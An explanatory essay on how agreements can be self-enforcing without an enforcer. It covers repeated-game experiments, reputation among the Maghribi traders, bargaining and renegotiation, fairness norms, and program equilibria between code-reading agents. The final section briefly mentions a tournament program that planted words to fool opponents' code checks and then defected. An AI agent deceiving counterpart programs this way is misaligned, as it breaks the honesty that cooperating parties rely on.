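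About half of the experienced subjects still defected when cooperation was an equilibrium, and the rate varied greatly between experiments. With a d of 0.875 and small gains and losses from cheating, 86% cooperated in the seventh game. With a d of 0.75, hardly anyone cooperated in an experiment where a cooperator who met a cheat lost eight times what mutual cooperation would have paid. The compliance condition was easily met there too, because a g of 1 puts the threshold at 0.5. But the condition leaves out the victim's loss, because it assumes each player is sure the other will cooperate.

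A stricter test asks whether cooperation is worth trying for someone who thinks it equally likely that her partner will follow the grim trigger or will always defect. If Ann performs, she gets u/(1 − d) from the first kind of partner and loses 1 to the second. If she breaks the deal, she gets 12 from the first and nothing from the second. Performing is the better choice when

u/(1 − d) − 1 ≥ 12, or d ≥ 1 − u/13.

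Bob's threshold is 1 − v/5. By this test, d must reach 0.54 under the Nash terms, 0.52 under the Kalai-Smorodinsky terms and 0.69 under the egalitarian terms. The Kalai-Smorodinsky terms lose most of their advantage because Bob's small share makes it riskier for him to keep trusting Ann.

The stricter test predicts behaviour somewhat better. By the fifteenth game, 63% of subjects cooperated where the payoffs passed it and 20% where they failed it. But cooperation was high only where the payoffs passed by a wide enough margin that a subject could sensibly cooperate even if she thought her partner would probably defect. This suggests that an agreement that only just meets the compliance condition is less likely to be kept.

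Most subjects seem to have cooperated out of self-interest. In a study by Dreber and colleagues that the survey describes, people who gave more money to a stranger in a separate task cooperated more than others only when repetition couldn't sustain cooperation. The most common stated reason for cooperating was to earn the most points in the long run. The strategies subjects used also fit the theory fairly well. Three simple ones account for most of the behaviour: always defecting, the grim trigger, and *tit-for-tat*, which starts by cooperating and then copies the partner's last move.

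### A known last round

If Ann and Bob know that they will deal for exactly ten years, both will break the deal in the tenth, because nothing comes after it. Good conduct in the ninth year then can't earn a reward in the tenth, so both will break the deal in the ninth as well, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier year. The argument holds only if the final round has a single equilibrium, as a prisoner's dilemma does, and if Ann and Bob are straightforward maximisers. Constrained maximisers who recognised each other would keep the deal even in the tenth year.

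If nobody knows which round will be the last, cooperation doesn't have to unravel from the end, even if the dealings are likely to be short. Dal Bó (2005), in *Cooperation under the Shadow of the Future*, compared games of a fixed length with games that ended at random but had the same expected length, and found more cooperation in the games that ended at random. In games of fixed length, people often cooperate at the start instead of reasoning all the way back from the known end, but cooperation collapses in the last rounds.

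Ernesto Reuben and Sigrid Suetens isolated the last round more directly. Their subjects could choose one action in case the round was the last and another in case it was not. They cooperated more when the game might continue. Few cooperated in a last round, even when they knew that their partner was cooperating in it. This suggests that much of what looks like a cooperative disposition is concern for the next round. The result doesn't contradict the evidence that promises matter, because these subjects had made none.

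### Breaches that are hard to see

Suppose Ann's contribution sometimes falls short because of hail, and Bob sees the shortfall but not its cause. If he ignores it, she can cheat and blame the weather, but if he ends their dealings, he punishes an honest partner and himself. He must still carry out this threat sometimes, even though both know that nobody cheated, because otherwise it would not deter cheating.

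This can be expensive. Suppose that each year there is a 10% chance that one of them will wrongly appear to have broken the deal, and that d is 0.9. Under the grim trigger, Ann's average payoff from the Nash terms, weighted by the discount factor, is

(1 − 0.9) × 6/(1 − 0.9 × 0.9) ≈ 3.2,

a little over half of what she would get if Bob could always see what she had done. She still prefers to perform, because one successful breach followed by nothing is worth only 1.2 on the same scale. The threat works, but it destroys nearly half of what it protects.

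A more forgiving plan wastes less, and subjects become more forgiving when they can't be sure what the other player chose. In an experiment by Fudenberg, Rand and Dreber, the computer reversed each player's choice with a probability of one eighth. Strategies that tolerated a first apparent defection, or returned to cooperation after punishing one, accounted for about 74% of behaviour, compared with 47% without errors.

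Occasional errors in reports of a partner's choices have little effect on cooperation, but frequent errors reduce it sharply. Aoyagi, Bhaskar and Fréchette gave subjects reports that were wrong 10% of the time. Among experienced subjects, 73% opened by cooperating if both players could see both reports, and 61% if each saw only the report about the other, compared with 65% when the information was accurate. Hitoshi Matsushima and Tomohisa Toyama found opening cooperation of 78% when reports were wrong 10% of the time, but only 44% when they were wrong 40% of the time. Dal Bó and Fréchette's estimates imply about 43% for a single dealing with the same payoffs, so errors that frequent seem to have removed the whole benefit of repetition.

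### Changing partners

So far Ann has had only Bob to deal with. If she can cheat him and find a new partner next year who hasn't heard about it, she can get 12 every year, and she will break her word whatever her discount factor.

In a 1986 book, Sugden proposed a remedy that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls the Humean strategy. A person following it keeps agreements with innocent partners and breaks them with guilty ones. Someone is guilty if she has ever broken an agreement with an innocent partner, which is called an offensive breach. Breaking an agreement with a guilty partner is a defensive breach and does not make a person guilty, so people can punish cheats without becoming cheats themselves.

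If everyone follows this strategy and knows everyone's record, the compliance condition is the same as before. If Ann cheats, she gets 12 once and then 0 from every partner she meets. But d now depends on the chance that she will deal with anyone in the community, which may be far higher than the chance of meeting Bob again. Suppose that d is 0.9 and that each year she meets one of ten possible partners at random. Under the Nash terms, she gains 6 by cheating Bob. Her future dealings with all ten partners are worth 0.9/(1 − 0.9) × 6, or 54, of which her dealings with Bob account for 5.4. She therefore does slightly better by cheating if only Bob refuses to deal with her again, but she loses 54 to gain 6 if all ten refuse.

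News doesn't always travel, though. Suppose that each future partner knows Ann's record with probability q and otherwise treats her as innocent. Once she is guilty, she does best to go on cheating whoever will still deal with her, so the condition becomes

dq ≥ 1 − u/12.

Poor information has the same effect as impatience. With d at 0.9, breach is unprofitable under the Nash terms only if at least about 56% of Ann's partners know what she did. The threshold is 44% under the Kalai-Smorodinsky terms and 74% under the egalitarian terms.

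A further problem arises when Ann isn't sure whether her partner is innocent. She loses 1 if she performs for a guilty partner, but she loses a good name worth 54 if she breaks an agreement with an innocent one. She therefore does better to perform for anyone with more than about a 2% chance of being innocent. But if everyone is equally careful, cheats with merely doubtful records will go unpunished.

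In theory, a small group can sustain cooperation without records. The economist Michihiro Kandori showed in 1992 that cooperation can be an equilibrium among anonymous players if each stops cooperating with everyone after meeting a single defector. Defection then spreads through the group and eventually reaches the person who started it. This threat has little effect in laboratory experiments. John Duffy and Jack Ochs found that subjects in fixed pairs learned to cooperate, whereas cooperation in anonymous groups of six and fourteen fell to the levels usual in single dealings. Gabriele Camera and Marco Casari found steady cooperation in anonymous groups of four, but the payoffs in their experiment would have produced a good deal of cooperation even without repetition.

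Camera and Casari's groups of four cooperated more when they could see who had done what than when they saw everyone's actions without names. By the second round, 89% cooperated with a new partner who had cooperated with somebody else in the first, and 62% with one who had defected. When the partner was the same person as before, the figures were 96% and 40%. People respond to how someone treated a third party, as Sugden's strategy requires, but they respond more strongly when they were the victim.

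### The Maghribi traders

The best-known historical case involves a much larger group, the Maghribis. These Jewish merchants with roots in North Africa traded across the Muslim Mediterranean in the eleventh century through agents in distant ports. An agent could run off with the goods or understate the price he got for them. Many of the merchants' letters survived in a synagogue in Fustat, now part of Cairo.

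Avner Greif, an economic historian, argued in *Reputation and Coalitions in Medieval Trade* (1989) that the Maghribi traders controlled their agents by reputation. An agent who cheated one merchant could expect to lose the business of the others too. In *The Maghribi traders*, Greif (2012) uses a model to explain why a merchant who had lost nothing would turn away a useful agent. All agents in the model are equally inclined to cheat, but if everyone expects merchants to shun a known cheat, he has less future business to lose than other agents do. He is therefore more likely to cheat again, so a merchant who hires somebody else is serving his own interests, not just punishing the cheat for the good of the community.

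The same model has another outcome. If people expect only the injured merchant to react, a cheat has as much to lose as anyone, and the other merchants have no reason to avoid him. Greif thinks this was closer to the situation in twelfth-century Genoa, where courts mattered more. (The argument works best when a replacement is easy to find. A merchant who would have to search for one may prefer to keep an agent who cheated a stranger.)

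The letters contain cases that fit Greif's account. Abūn ben Sadaqa, a trader in Jerusalem accused of embezzling a Maghribi elder's money, complained that his correspondent was ashamed to receive his letters. Yaḥyā ben Mūsā, a Tunisian agent, wrote that people who owed him money were withholding it because of a dispute with a merchant in Egypt. About 15% of the letters' content concerns the conduct of other traders. Greif also found that 71% of the Maghribi traders acted as both merchants and agents, compared with 21% in Genoa. This fits his theory because an agent with his own capital abroad has more for others to withhold.

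Edwards and Ogilvie, in *Contract Enforcement, Institutions, and Social Capital*, reject this account. They argue that none of Greif's examples shows that a coalition existed, and that the traders used the legal system to enforce agreements with agents overseas. They accept that some traders formed a web of trusted associates that helped enforce agreements informally, so the disagreement is partly about how much reputation contributed to enforcement and how far it extended.

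Greif replies that he never denied the traders went to court. By his count, the works that Edwards and Ogilvie cite contain only four disputes over agency in Jewish courts and no actual dispute in a Muslim court. Edwards and Ogilvie answer that the surviving papers are too selective a sample to measure how important the law was.

Many papers from Jewish courts survived, mostly about marriages, divorces and inheritances, so the shortage of trade disputes among them is some evidence for Greif. But a synagogue's discarded papers are a poorer guide to Muslim courts. The small number of lawsuits is also consistent with effective courts, because an effective court, like an effective threat of exclusion, would seldom have to be used.

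Yaḥyā's case is more informative. The Egyptian merchant had appealed to a court several times without getting his money. In a further appeal, he threatened to tell Jewish communities "in east and west" about Yaḥyā's conduct if the court did not settle the matter. At least in this dispute, he seems to have thought that publicity could get him paid when the court had not. Yaḥyā wanted a hearing so that he could clear his name.

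The Maghribi case supports Greif's claim about the power of reputation, but it doesn't show that reputation could have worked without courts. Greif himself says that courts publicised misconduct and helped to define it. Experimental subjects in anonymous groups of fourteen failed to sustain cooperation, whereas the known Maghribi partners and agents number at least 550. A group that large needs a way to establish who broke an agreement and to spread the news, and a court can do both even if it can't make anyone pay.

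## How do the terms change when only self-enforcing agreements are possible?

Suppose two partners can together make a product that will sell for $1, but until it is finished either of them can steal it and sell it for $0.60. Tatur (2024), in *On Bargaining Norms as Solutions to Cost–Minimization Problems*, uses this example to show how the lack of an enforcer can rule out every way of dividing a gain. Each partner will wait for the finished product only if his share is at least $0.60, but two such shares add up to $1.20. A partner who expects the other to steal will want to steal first, so they never finish the product.

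A punishment for stealing makes some divisions possible. If a thief loses m dollars through guilt, gossip or a fine, a partner whose share is x stays honest as long as x is at least 0.60 − m. The partner with the smaller share is more tempted to steal, so an even split needs a punishment of $0.10, while a split of $0.70 to $0.30 needs $0.30. If one partner has to spend $0.05 to steal and the other can steal for free, the division that needs the least punishment gives $0.525 to the partner who can steal for free. He gets the larger share without threatening anyone, because keeping him honest with a smaller one would take a larger punishment.

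### Bargaining over the deals that will last

When Ann and Bob deal every year, the punishment for a breach is the loss of future business. If a breach ends their cooperation for good, the compliance condition requires that Ann get at least 12(1 − d) a year and Bob at least 4(1 − d), where d is their discount factor. They can still use Nash's theory to choose terms, but only among deals that meet both conditions. The theory also requires a feasible set that includes the no-deal outcome and all lotteries, so suppose they can draw lots at the outset between a lasting deal and no dealings.

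| d | Least Ann will keep to | Least Bob will keep to | Nash terms | Kalai-Smorodinsky terms |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.9 | 1.2 | 0.4 | (6, 3) | (7, 2.5) |
| 0.6 | 4.8 | 1.6 | (6, 3) | (6.6, 2.7) |
| 0.5 | 6 | 2 | (6, 3) | (6.86, 2.57) |
| 0.45 | 6.6 | 2.2 | (6.6, 2.7) | (7.02, 2.49) |
| 0.4 | 7.2 | 2.4 | (7.2, 2.4) | (7.2, 2.4) |
| 0.35 | 7.8 | 2.6 | None | None |

The Nash terms stay at (6, 3) until d falls below 0.5. At 0.45 Ann would break that deal, and the best remaining one by Nash's rule is (6.6, 2.7). Ann has more to gain from a breach than Bob does, so he has to give her more to keep her from breaking the deal. This gives her a reason to seem less patient than she is. In Rubinstein's bargaining game she would have a reason to seem more patient, because impatient bargainers get worse terms. But if Ann seems too impatient, they can't keep any constant division. At 0.35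 she would need 7.8 and Bob 2.6, which is more than any deal can provide.

At a discount factor of 0.35, they could still take turns, with one performing alone this year and the other next year. Ann would accept a loss of 1 now for a gain of 12 next year, and Bob would accept the same loss for a gain of 4. If Ann performs first, taking turns is worth about as much as a steady 2.4 a year to her and 2.7 to Bob. So they can still cooperate to some extent, but Ann forgoes most of what she could have gained.

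The Kalai-Smorodinsky terms, by contrast, move from (7.2, 2.4) to about (6.86, 2.57) at a d of 0.5, although Ann and Bob could still keep the old terms. The most Ann could get from a lasting deal has fallen from 12 to 8, and the most Bob could get from 4 to 3. These are their ideal payoffs, so the rule again violates Nash's axiom of independence of irrelevant alternatives. The terms have already moved at a d of 0.9, when only the most extreme deals have gone.

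Deals that nobody would keep seem a good example of irrelevant alternatives, which favours Nash's rule. A defender of the Kalai-Smorodinsky rule could reply that Ann was never going to get 12, so (7.2, 2.4) rested on a mistake about what was possible. Nash's rule is easier to apply, however, because the parties only need to check that they would keep the terms it selects, whereas the Kalai-Smorodinsky rule requires them to know exactly which extreme deals would last.

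The egalitarian solution does worst here. When d is below two thirds, every self-enforcing deal gives Ann more than Bob, so they can gain equally only by making no deal. Ann can't fix this by giving up her extra gain, because she would then cheat.

*Intermittent Strategic Cooperation of Two Selfish Agents on Graphs* (Shedlezki and Agmon, 2026) applies the same two steps to a pair of travellers with separate destinations. The travellers can save time by passing certain points together, but either may leave the other at any moment. Shedlezki and Agmon prove that an equilibrium always exists and that any cooperation in it occupies a single stretch of the journey. Their algorithm first lists the equilibria worth considering, and the travellers then use a bargaining solution to choose among them.

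### Terms that need little punishment

A community that has to punish cheats might care about compliance as well as the bargainers themselves. It would like terms that need little punishment, and Tatur shows that this aim can lead to several of the familiar bargaining solutions.

Suppose Ann and Bob are dividing six coins. Each coin is worth 2 to Ann and 1 to Bob, who has no use for more than four. This gives the same feasible set as before. The deal (6, 3) gives them three coins each, and (7.2, 2.4) gives Ann 3.6 coins and Bob 2.4.

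Suppose first that anyone who takes more than the agreed share has the same chance r of ending up with nothing, however much they take. A cheat then does best by trying to take everything, so Ann keeps the agreement if it gives her at least 12(1 − r), and Bob if it gives him at least 4(1 − r). These are the compliance conditions with r in place of d. The Kalai-Smorodinsky terms therefore need the smallest r, 0.4.

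The result changes if larger grabs are riskier. Suppose each extra coin a cheat tries to take adds k to the chance of losing everything. If Ann has a coins, a very small grab gains her 2 per coin taken but loses her an average of 2ak per coin taken, because she risks the 2a she already has. She stays honest if k is at least 1/a, and Bob stays honest if k is at least 1/b, where b is his number of coins. The smallest k that keeps both honest is 1/3, when they have three coins each, which is the Nash solution. The Kalai-Smorodinsky terms would need a k of about 0.42, because Bob has less to lose there.

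Tatur also proves that if two people have the same attitude to risk and punishments treat them alike, an even split of the money is the only division that can be easier to enforce than every other. This explains why a society might prefer some terms, but not how it would find them. A society could keep enforcing a difficult custom for a long time if nobody had tried an easier one.

### Easier to keep, harder to reach

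So far a longer future has only helped cooperation, because more deals last when d is higher. Political scientists who studied cooperation between states in the 1980s drew the same lesson from the repeated prisoner's dilemma. Fearon (1998), in *Bargaining, Enforcement, and International Cooperation*, argued that they had left out bargaining over terms. States must agree on terms before they can keep them, and the longer they expect the terms to last, the more reason they have to hold out for better ones.

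In Fearon's model, two states first choose between two deals, each waiting for the other to give in, and then play a repeated prisoner's dilemma under the chosen deal. Suppose Ann wants (8, 2) and Bob wants (6, 3). If d is below 0.5, neither deal would last, because Bob would break the first and Ann the second, so they have no reason to argue over which to choose. If d is above 0.5, both deals would last, and each party may hold out for its favourite.

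Let r be the rate at which Ann and Bob discount the future, so that a low r means patience. By holding out, Ann goes without the 6 a year she could have by giving in. If Bob gives in, she gains an extra 2 a year for good, which is worth 2/r. She is just willing to go on waiting if Bob's yearly rate of giving in, multiplied by 2/r, equals 6, so that rate must be 3r. Bob goes without 2 a year in the hope of an extra 1, so Ann's rate must be 2r. The expected delay is therefore

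1/(3r + 2r) = 1/(5r).

This comes to two years if they discount at 10% a year and four years at 5%. (The game also has equilibria in which one of them gives in at once.)

In this equilibrium, delay destroys one sixth of the deal's expected value to Ann and Bob at any r, because patient people mind waiting less. So the longer wait is no worse for them, but it is worse for anyone who has to live through the extra years and is less patient, as the public might be in an arms race.

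Fearon's result depends heavily on the assumption that only two deals are possible. If the parties can propose any compromise and know each other's payoffs, they typically agree at once, as in Rubinstein's game. Delay can still occur if neither knows how much the other loses by waiting. Parties then hold out to show that they lose little by waiting, and more patient parties must hold out longer to prove it. Fearon concedes that bargaining theory gives no clear answer about which of these patterns to expect.

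As evidence, Fearon points to accounts of international negotiations, in which disputes over terms often seem to cause more trouble than fear of cheating. Robert Putnam and Nicholas Bayne, for example, found little sign that such fear hampered the 1978 Bonn economic summit. But in Fearon's own model, states that expect every deal to fail won't negotiate seriously, so the negotiations that historians can study are mostly those in which the parties already expected to be able to keep a deal. Fear of cheating may have prevented many others, so these accounts may understate its importance.

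His model also implies that when both states would suffer equally without a deal, a lopsided one is harder to keep, because the state with the worse terms has less to lose by cheating. A state that would suffer more than the other without a deal will put up with worse terms.

Even when agreements are enforceable, the parties can make one that is worse for everyone than another they could have made, because each believes the others would not confirm the better one. *Negotiated Binding Agreements* (Gavan, 2025) shows this in a model where an agreement takes effect only when all the parties confirm it, and they propose only actions they might actually agree to.

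### Bargaining again after a breach

Under the grim trigger, any breach ends cooperation for good, which requires that Ann and Bob never reopen talks. But if they could negotiate (6, 3) once, they could presumably do it again, and after a breach both would gain by returning to it. If Ann foresees this, she expects 12 this year and 6 a year afterwards, so she cheats.

One remedy is a punishment that the victim doesn't want to cancel. Suppose that if Ann cheats, she must perform alone for the next year before they return to (6, 3). Bob gets 4 in that year instead of 3, so he has no reason to forgive her early. Ann gains 6 by cheating and loses 7 a year later, so this deters her only if d is at least 6/7, or about 0.86. If she must perform alone for two years, the threshold falls to about 0.55, which is still above the grim trigger's 0.5.

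Ann and Bob could renegotiate even this punishment. If both performed under the terms (4, 4) during the penance, Bob would do just as well and Ann would be 5 better off. But if Ann expects Bob to agree to that, she expects to lose only 2 for each year of penance instead of 7, and one or two such years won't deter her.

In *A Theory of Disagreement in Repeated Games with Renegotiation*, Miller and Watson let the parties bargain at the start of every round, whether or not someone has cheated. In what they call a *contractual equilibrium*, the parties always agree on the plan with the highest total payoff they can sustain. They divide the gain over what would happen if that round's talks failed, using Nash's solution with fixed bargaining power. A breach changes what will happen if talks fail, so the cheat gets worse terms, but cooperation continues.

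One of their examples is a prisoner's dilemma in which the players can also pay each other money. Suppose that mutual cooperation pays 1 each, mutual defection pays nothing, and a player who exploits a cooperator gets 2 while the victim gets −1. (These numbers are invented.) Let the players have equal bargaining power and a d of 2/3. If one of them cheats, she gains 1. The next round then goes as follows:

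1. Both players expect that if they fail to agree, the cheat will cooperate alone. She would get −1 and her victim 2, and they would return to equal terms afterwards.
2. If they do agree, both cooperate and get 1 each, which raises their total from 1 to 2.
3. They split the extra 1 equally, so the cheat must end up with −0.5 and the victim with 2.5. The cheat therefore pays the victim 1.5.

A payment of 1.5 in the next round is worth 1 now, exactly what she gained by cheating. She would also carry out her part if the talks failed. If she refused to be the only one cooperating, she would save 1 now but face the same demand for 1.5 a round later.

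Cooperation in this example needs a d of 2/3, compared with 1/2 under the grim trigger, so the freedom to renegotiate makes it harder to sustain. But a breach wastes nothing, since the fine moves money from one player to the other. Miller and Watson find that bargaining power can change the total gains, whereas in Nash's theory it determines only how the parties divide them. In the example, a cheat with all the bargaining power would pay only 1, which would not deter her at the same d.

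Contractual equilibrium produces these results because it adds assumptions about how the parties interpret the outcome of their talks, which narrow the set of equilibrium payoffs. Simply adding a round of negotiation to a repeated game wouldn't have been enough. Miller and Watson (2023), in *An Active-Contracting Perspective on Equilibrium Selection in Relational Contracts*, show that earlier theorists' models of negotiation left the set unchanged, so a theorist still had to pick an equilibrium more or less arbitrarily.

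Most real contracts rely partly on courts and partly on the parties' own interests (Watson 2021, *Theoretical Foundations of Relational Incentive Contracts*). *Contract and Game Theory* (Watson 2013) applies contractual equilibrium to such contracts in relationships of limited length and shows that the part no court enforces still matters in the negotiation. *Relational Contracting, Negotiation, and External Enforcement* (Watson, Miller and Olsen 2020) finds that when parties to a long-term contract can renegotiate it, the best contract often has special terms for the current period and one set of terms for all future periods.

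### Threats that a reputation makes credible

In Nash's 1953 model, Ann's threat to burn Bob's stores won her the terms (8, 2), but only because an umpire would have made her carry it out. Dilip Abreu and David Pearce's *Bargaining, Reputation, and Equilibrium Selection in Repeated Games with Contracts* (2007) removes the need for an umpire to enforce threats. The parties keep taking actions that affect each other while they bargain, so Ann could burn some of Bob's stores in every round until one of them gives in.

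On its own, this game has many equilibria. Abreu and Pearce therefore add a small chance that each party is stubborn, meaning that it makes a fixed demand and behaves in a fixed way until the other accepts. A rational party can then gain by imitating a stubborn one. If the possible kinds of stubbornness are varied enough, the payoffs approach those of Nash's solution with threats as the chance of real stubbornness approaches zero. Ann can secure nearly 8 by demanding 8, refusing anything less and burning stores while she waits. Burning still harms her each time, but it now protects her reputation for stubbornness.

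In this model, though, reputation replaces the umpire only for threats, and a court would still enforce the terms once the parties accepted them. Ann and Bob could keep to (8, 2) without a court if d were at least 0.5 and a breach led back to (0, 0), but Abreu and Pearce's proof doesn't show that they would settle on it.

### What does a promise tell the other party?

Even a self-enforcing agreement may not reassure anyone. Suppose d is 0.6 and Ann and Bob have agreed on (6, 3). Each can either keep the deal for as long as the other does or break it every year. The table shows the total discounted payoffs for each combination.

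| | Bob keeps the deal | Bob always breaks it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| **Ann keeps the deal** | 15, 7.5 | −1, 4 |
| **Ann always breaks it** | 12, −1 | 0, 0 |

It is an equilibrium for both to keep the deal, and also for both to always break it. Ann wants Bob to keep it whether or not she plans to, because she gets 15 instead of −1 if she keeps it and 12 instead of 0 if she cheats. She would promise to keep it either way, so Bob learns nothing from her promise. Robert Aumann raised this objection in *Nash Equilibria Are Not Self-Enforcing* (1990), using a game played once that has the same feature.

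The promise may still be useful. If Ann thinks that Bob believes her, she does better by keeping her word, which would not be true if they dealt only once. Ann should keep the deal if she thinks there is at least a 25% chance that Bob will, and Bob's threshold is only about 22%. An agreement could create that much confidence just by drawing their attention to one equilibrium. On *Golden Balls*, finalists who promised to split were much more likely to do it, although cheats also had an incentive to promise. If many people dislike lying, a promise carries information that Aumann's argument leaves out.

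Luke and Matthew, Braithwaite's musicians, can learn more from each other's announcements. If Luke means to play tonight, he wants Matthew to be silent, and if he means to be silent, he would rather Matthew played. He therefore has no reason to mislead Matthew about his plans, though he may still prefer a different plan.

They can also let a coin decide. If it comes up heads, Luke plays and Matthew is silent, and if it comes up tails they do the reverse. Neither gains by disobeying the coin as long as the other obeys it. Game theorists call such an arrangement a *correlated equilibrium*: each player follows a signal because doing so is his best action if the others follow theirs. With a weighted coin, Luke and Matthew can share the evenings in any proportion, without an enforcer and without relying on future dealings. (No coin can help Ann and Bob if they deal only once, because each does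 better by breaking the deal whatever the coin shows.)

The musicians still have to bargain over the weighting of the coin, and the result depends on the disagreement point. Luke got only one evening in 14 under the Nash solution when the alternative was that both would play. But that outcome isn't self-enforcing, since each would rather be silent if he knew the other would play. Suppose instead that without a deal they end up in the equilibrium in which both choose at random. Luke then plays 90% of the time and Matthew 62.5%, and their average payoffs are 3.25 and 2.8. The Nash solution from this point gives Luke about 39% of the evenings, close to the 17 in 43 that Braithwaite thought fair. This result isn't unique, because there are two other equilibria, in each of which one musician plays alone. If they expect one of those without a deal, the musician who would be silent has nothing to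 bargain with.

### Fairness as a way of choosing an equilibrium

If Ann and Bob are patient enough, the folk theorem implies that they have a great many self-enforcing agreements to choose from. *Four levers of reciprocity across human societies* points out that their main difficulty is then choosing one.

Binmore (2006), in *Justice as a Natural Phenomenon*, proposes that humans acquired a sense of fairness to solve this problem. Friends who share a dish usually divide it without discussion because they have roughly the same idea of a fair share. Groups of our ancestors who could settle on an efficient equilibrium in this way would have avoided many fights over food.

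On this account nobody has a duty to be fair. People keep to fair terms because those terms are an equilibrium, and Binmore assumes that they will also cheat on the procedure for deciding what is fair whenever they can. He concludes that only a norm which gives nobody a reason to cheat could survive without outside enforcement. By his analysis, that norm is a weighted form of the egalitarian solution. If u₀ and v₀ are the parties' payoffs without a deal, it requires

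(u − u₀)/w₁ = (v − v₀)/w₂,

where the weights w₁ and w₂ express how much the society thinks each party deserves. With a reliable enforcer, such as a benign leader, his analysis leads instead to a utilitarian norm, which maximises a weighted sum of payoffs.

Psychology experiments give the egalitarian version some support. People who think they are acting fairly tend to share gains in proportion to each person's perceived worth, which may depend on status, effort or need. But the theory will fit almost any division if we choose the weights afterwards. Binmore therefore predicts that, in a stable setting, social evolution will change the weights until the fair terms coincide with the Nash solution. For Ann and Bob, those weights are 2 to 1, which gives (6, 3).

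His own experiment with Swierzbinski and colleagues supports only part of this, because different groups came to consider different terms fair. Under the theory, fairness also does little to protect the weak in the long run, because the weights come to reflect what each party could have got by hard bargaining.

Fairness could still affect the terms when circumstances change faster than the weights do. Suppose Ann and Bob are used to weights of 2 to 1, and then their dealings become less likely to continue, so d falls to 0.45. Every deal that would last now gives Ann at least 2.4 times as much as Bob. If both insist on the old idea of fairness, they will make no deal, although (6.6, 2.7) would last and leave both better off.

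## Can programs that read each other's code keep an agreement?

Gauthier's argument works best for transparent agents, and the experiments suggest that people are far from transparent. Computer programs can be more transparent, because someone who reads a program's code may be able to work out what it will do. Suppose Ann and Bob have agreed on (6, 3) and each sends a program to act for them. They will deal only once, and nobody will enforce the agreement.

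In a *program game*, each party submits a program, and each program receives the other's source code before it keeps or breaks the deal. A *program equilibrium* is a Nash equilibrium of this game, so neither party could do better by changing only its own program. Caspar Oesterheld, a researcher at Carnegie Mellon University, says in Filan's interview *49 - Caspar Oesterheld on Program Equilibrium* (2026) that the setting dates from about 1984 and that several later papers reinvented it. Moshe Tennenholtz named the equilibrium in 2004.

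### An exact copy

Tennenholtz's program keeps the deal if the other program's code is identical to its own, and otherwise breaks it. If Ann and Bob both submit this program, both copies keep the deal, and Ann gets 6 and Bob gets 3. If Bob submits anything else, Ann's program breaks the deal, so he gets at most 0 instead of 3. Ann would likewise get at most 0 instead of 6 if she switched, so the two copies are in equilibrium.

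This doesn't make it rational to keep an agreement in the original prisoner's dilemma. Choosing a program is an earlier, visible move, and as Binmore said, such a move turns the dilemma into a larger game.

This program cooperates only with exact copies of itself. If Bob's version has an extra space, or is worded "if the programs differ, break, otherwise perform", both programs break the deal even though both parties meant to keep it. Ann and Bob could avoid this by agreeing on the text when they agree on the terms, but people who write their programs separately, perhaps years apart, could not.

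Looser checks of the text are easy to fool. In an early tournament, many entrants wrote programs that searched their opponents' code for particular words. As Oesterheld remembers it, the winning program contained such words and defected anyway.

### Cooperation by proof

A sturdier program would respond to what the other program does, regardless of how it is written. Suppose Ann's program searches for a proof of the statement "if this program performs, the other one performs too", and performs only if it finds one. If Bob's program is the same apart from its spacing, the two always act alike and the proof is easy. If Bob's program always breaks the deal, finding a proof would make Ann's program perform, which would make the statement false. A sound proof system contains no proofs of false statements, so the search fails and her program breaks the deal.

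*Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (2014), by Mihály Barasz and colleagues, uses a simpler rule. The program keeps the deal if it can prove that the other program will keep it, and otherwise breaks it. Löb's theorem, a result in mathematical logic, shows that two such programs can cooperate even though each seems to need the other's decision before it can reach its own.

The theorem concerns formal systems that can prove facts about arithmetic and about their own proofs. It states that if such a system can prove "if there is a proof of P, then P is true", it can also prove P. One might expect the system to be able to prove the first statement for every P, since its proofs are supposed to be reliable. According to the theorem, it can do so only when it can prove P anyway. The argument for cooperation then has four steps:

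1. Let P be the statement that both programs perform, and suppose there is a proof of P.
2. Ann's program would find this proof, which shows that Bob's program performs, so hers would perform. Bob's would perform for the same reason, so P would be true.
3. This reasoning uses only the code of the two programs, so the system can prove "if there is a proof of P, then P is true".
4. By Löb's theorem, there is a proof of P. Both programs find it, and both perform.

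Each program has to search for a proof that the other will keep the agreement. Suppose each instead searched for a proof that the other would break it, broke it on finding one, and otherwise kept it. The same four steps would then show that both programs break the agreement.

A program that searches for a proof without limit may never learn that none exists. Andrew Critch addressed this problem in *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (2016). Oesterheld explains that a version of Löb's theorem still holds when programs check only proofs up to a set length. Two programs with different limits can cooperate if both limits are high enough.

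A harder problem is that many programs are too opaque for proofs. *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* (Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2024) gives the example of a large neural network, where it may be difficult or impossible to prove anything about the output.

### Cooperation by simulation

Ann's program could also run Bob's program, see what it does and copy it. But if Bob's program does the same, each run starts another and none of them finishes. *Robust program equilibrium* (Oesterheld, 2018) solves this by having Ann's program, with a small probability ε, keep the agreement without looking at Bob's program. Otherwise, it runs Bob's program against Ann's and copies what Bob's does.

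When two of these programs meet, each run has a chance ε of cooperating outright, which ends the chain, so the chain eventually ends. The last program in the chain cooperates, the one before copies it, and so on back to the start, so both parties' programs cooperate. If ε is 0.05, the chain contains 20 runs on average. Oesterheld compares the program to tit-for-tat, with the outright cooperation corresponding to tit-for-tat's opening move.

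Suppose Bob submits this program and Ann tries to exploit it with one that always breaks the deal. Bob's program keeps the deal only when it doesn't look, which happens with probability 0.05, so Ann gets 12 with that probability and 0 otherwise. Her expected payoff is 0.6, compared with 6 for an honest program.

She might do better by cheating only some of the time. Let x be the probability that her program performs. Bob's program then performs with probability y = ε + (1 − ε)x, and Ann can expect

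6xy − x(1 − y) + 12(1 − x)y = 12y − x − 5xy.

The table gives her expected payoff when ε is 0.05, with the same calculation for the egalitarian terms.

| How often Ann's program performs | How often Bob's performs | Ann's payoff under (6, 3) | Ann's payoff under (4, 4) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Never | 5% | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| 25% | 29% | 2.84 | 2.70 |
| 50% | 53% | 4.49 | 3.96 |
| 75% | 76% | 5.54 | 4.40 |
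| Always | 100% | 6.00 | 4.00 |

Under (6, 3), Ann does best with a program that always performs, as long as ε is at most 1/7. Bob has even less reason to cheat, since always performing is best for him at any ε up to 3/4.

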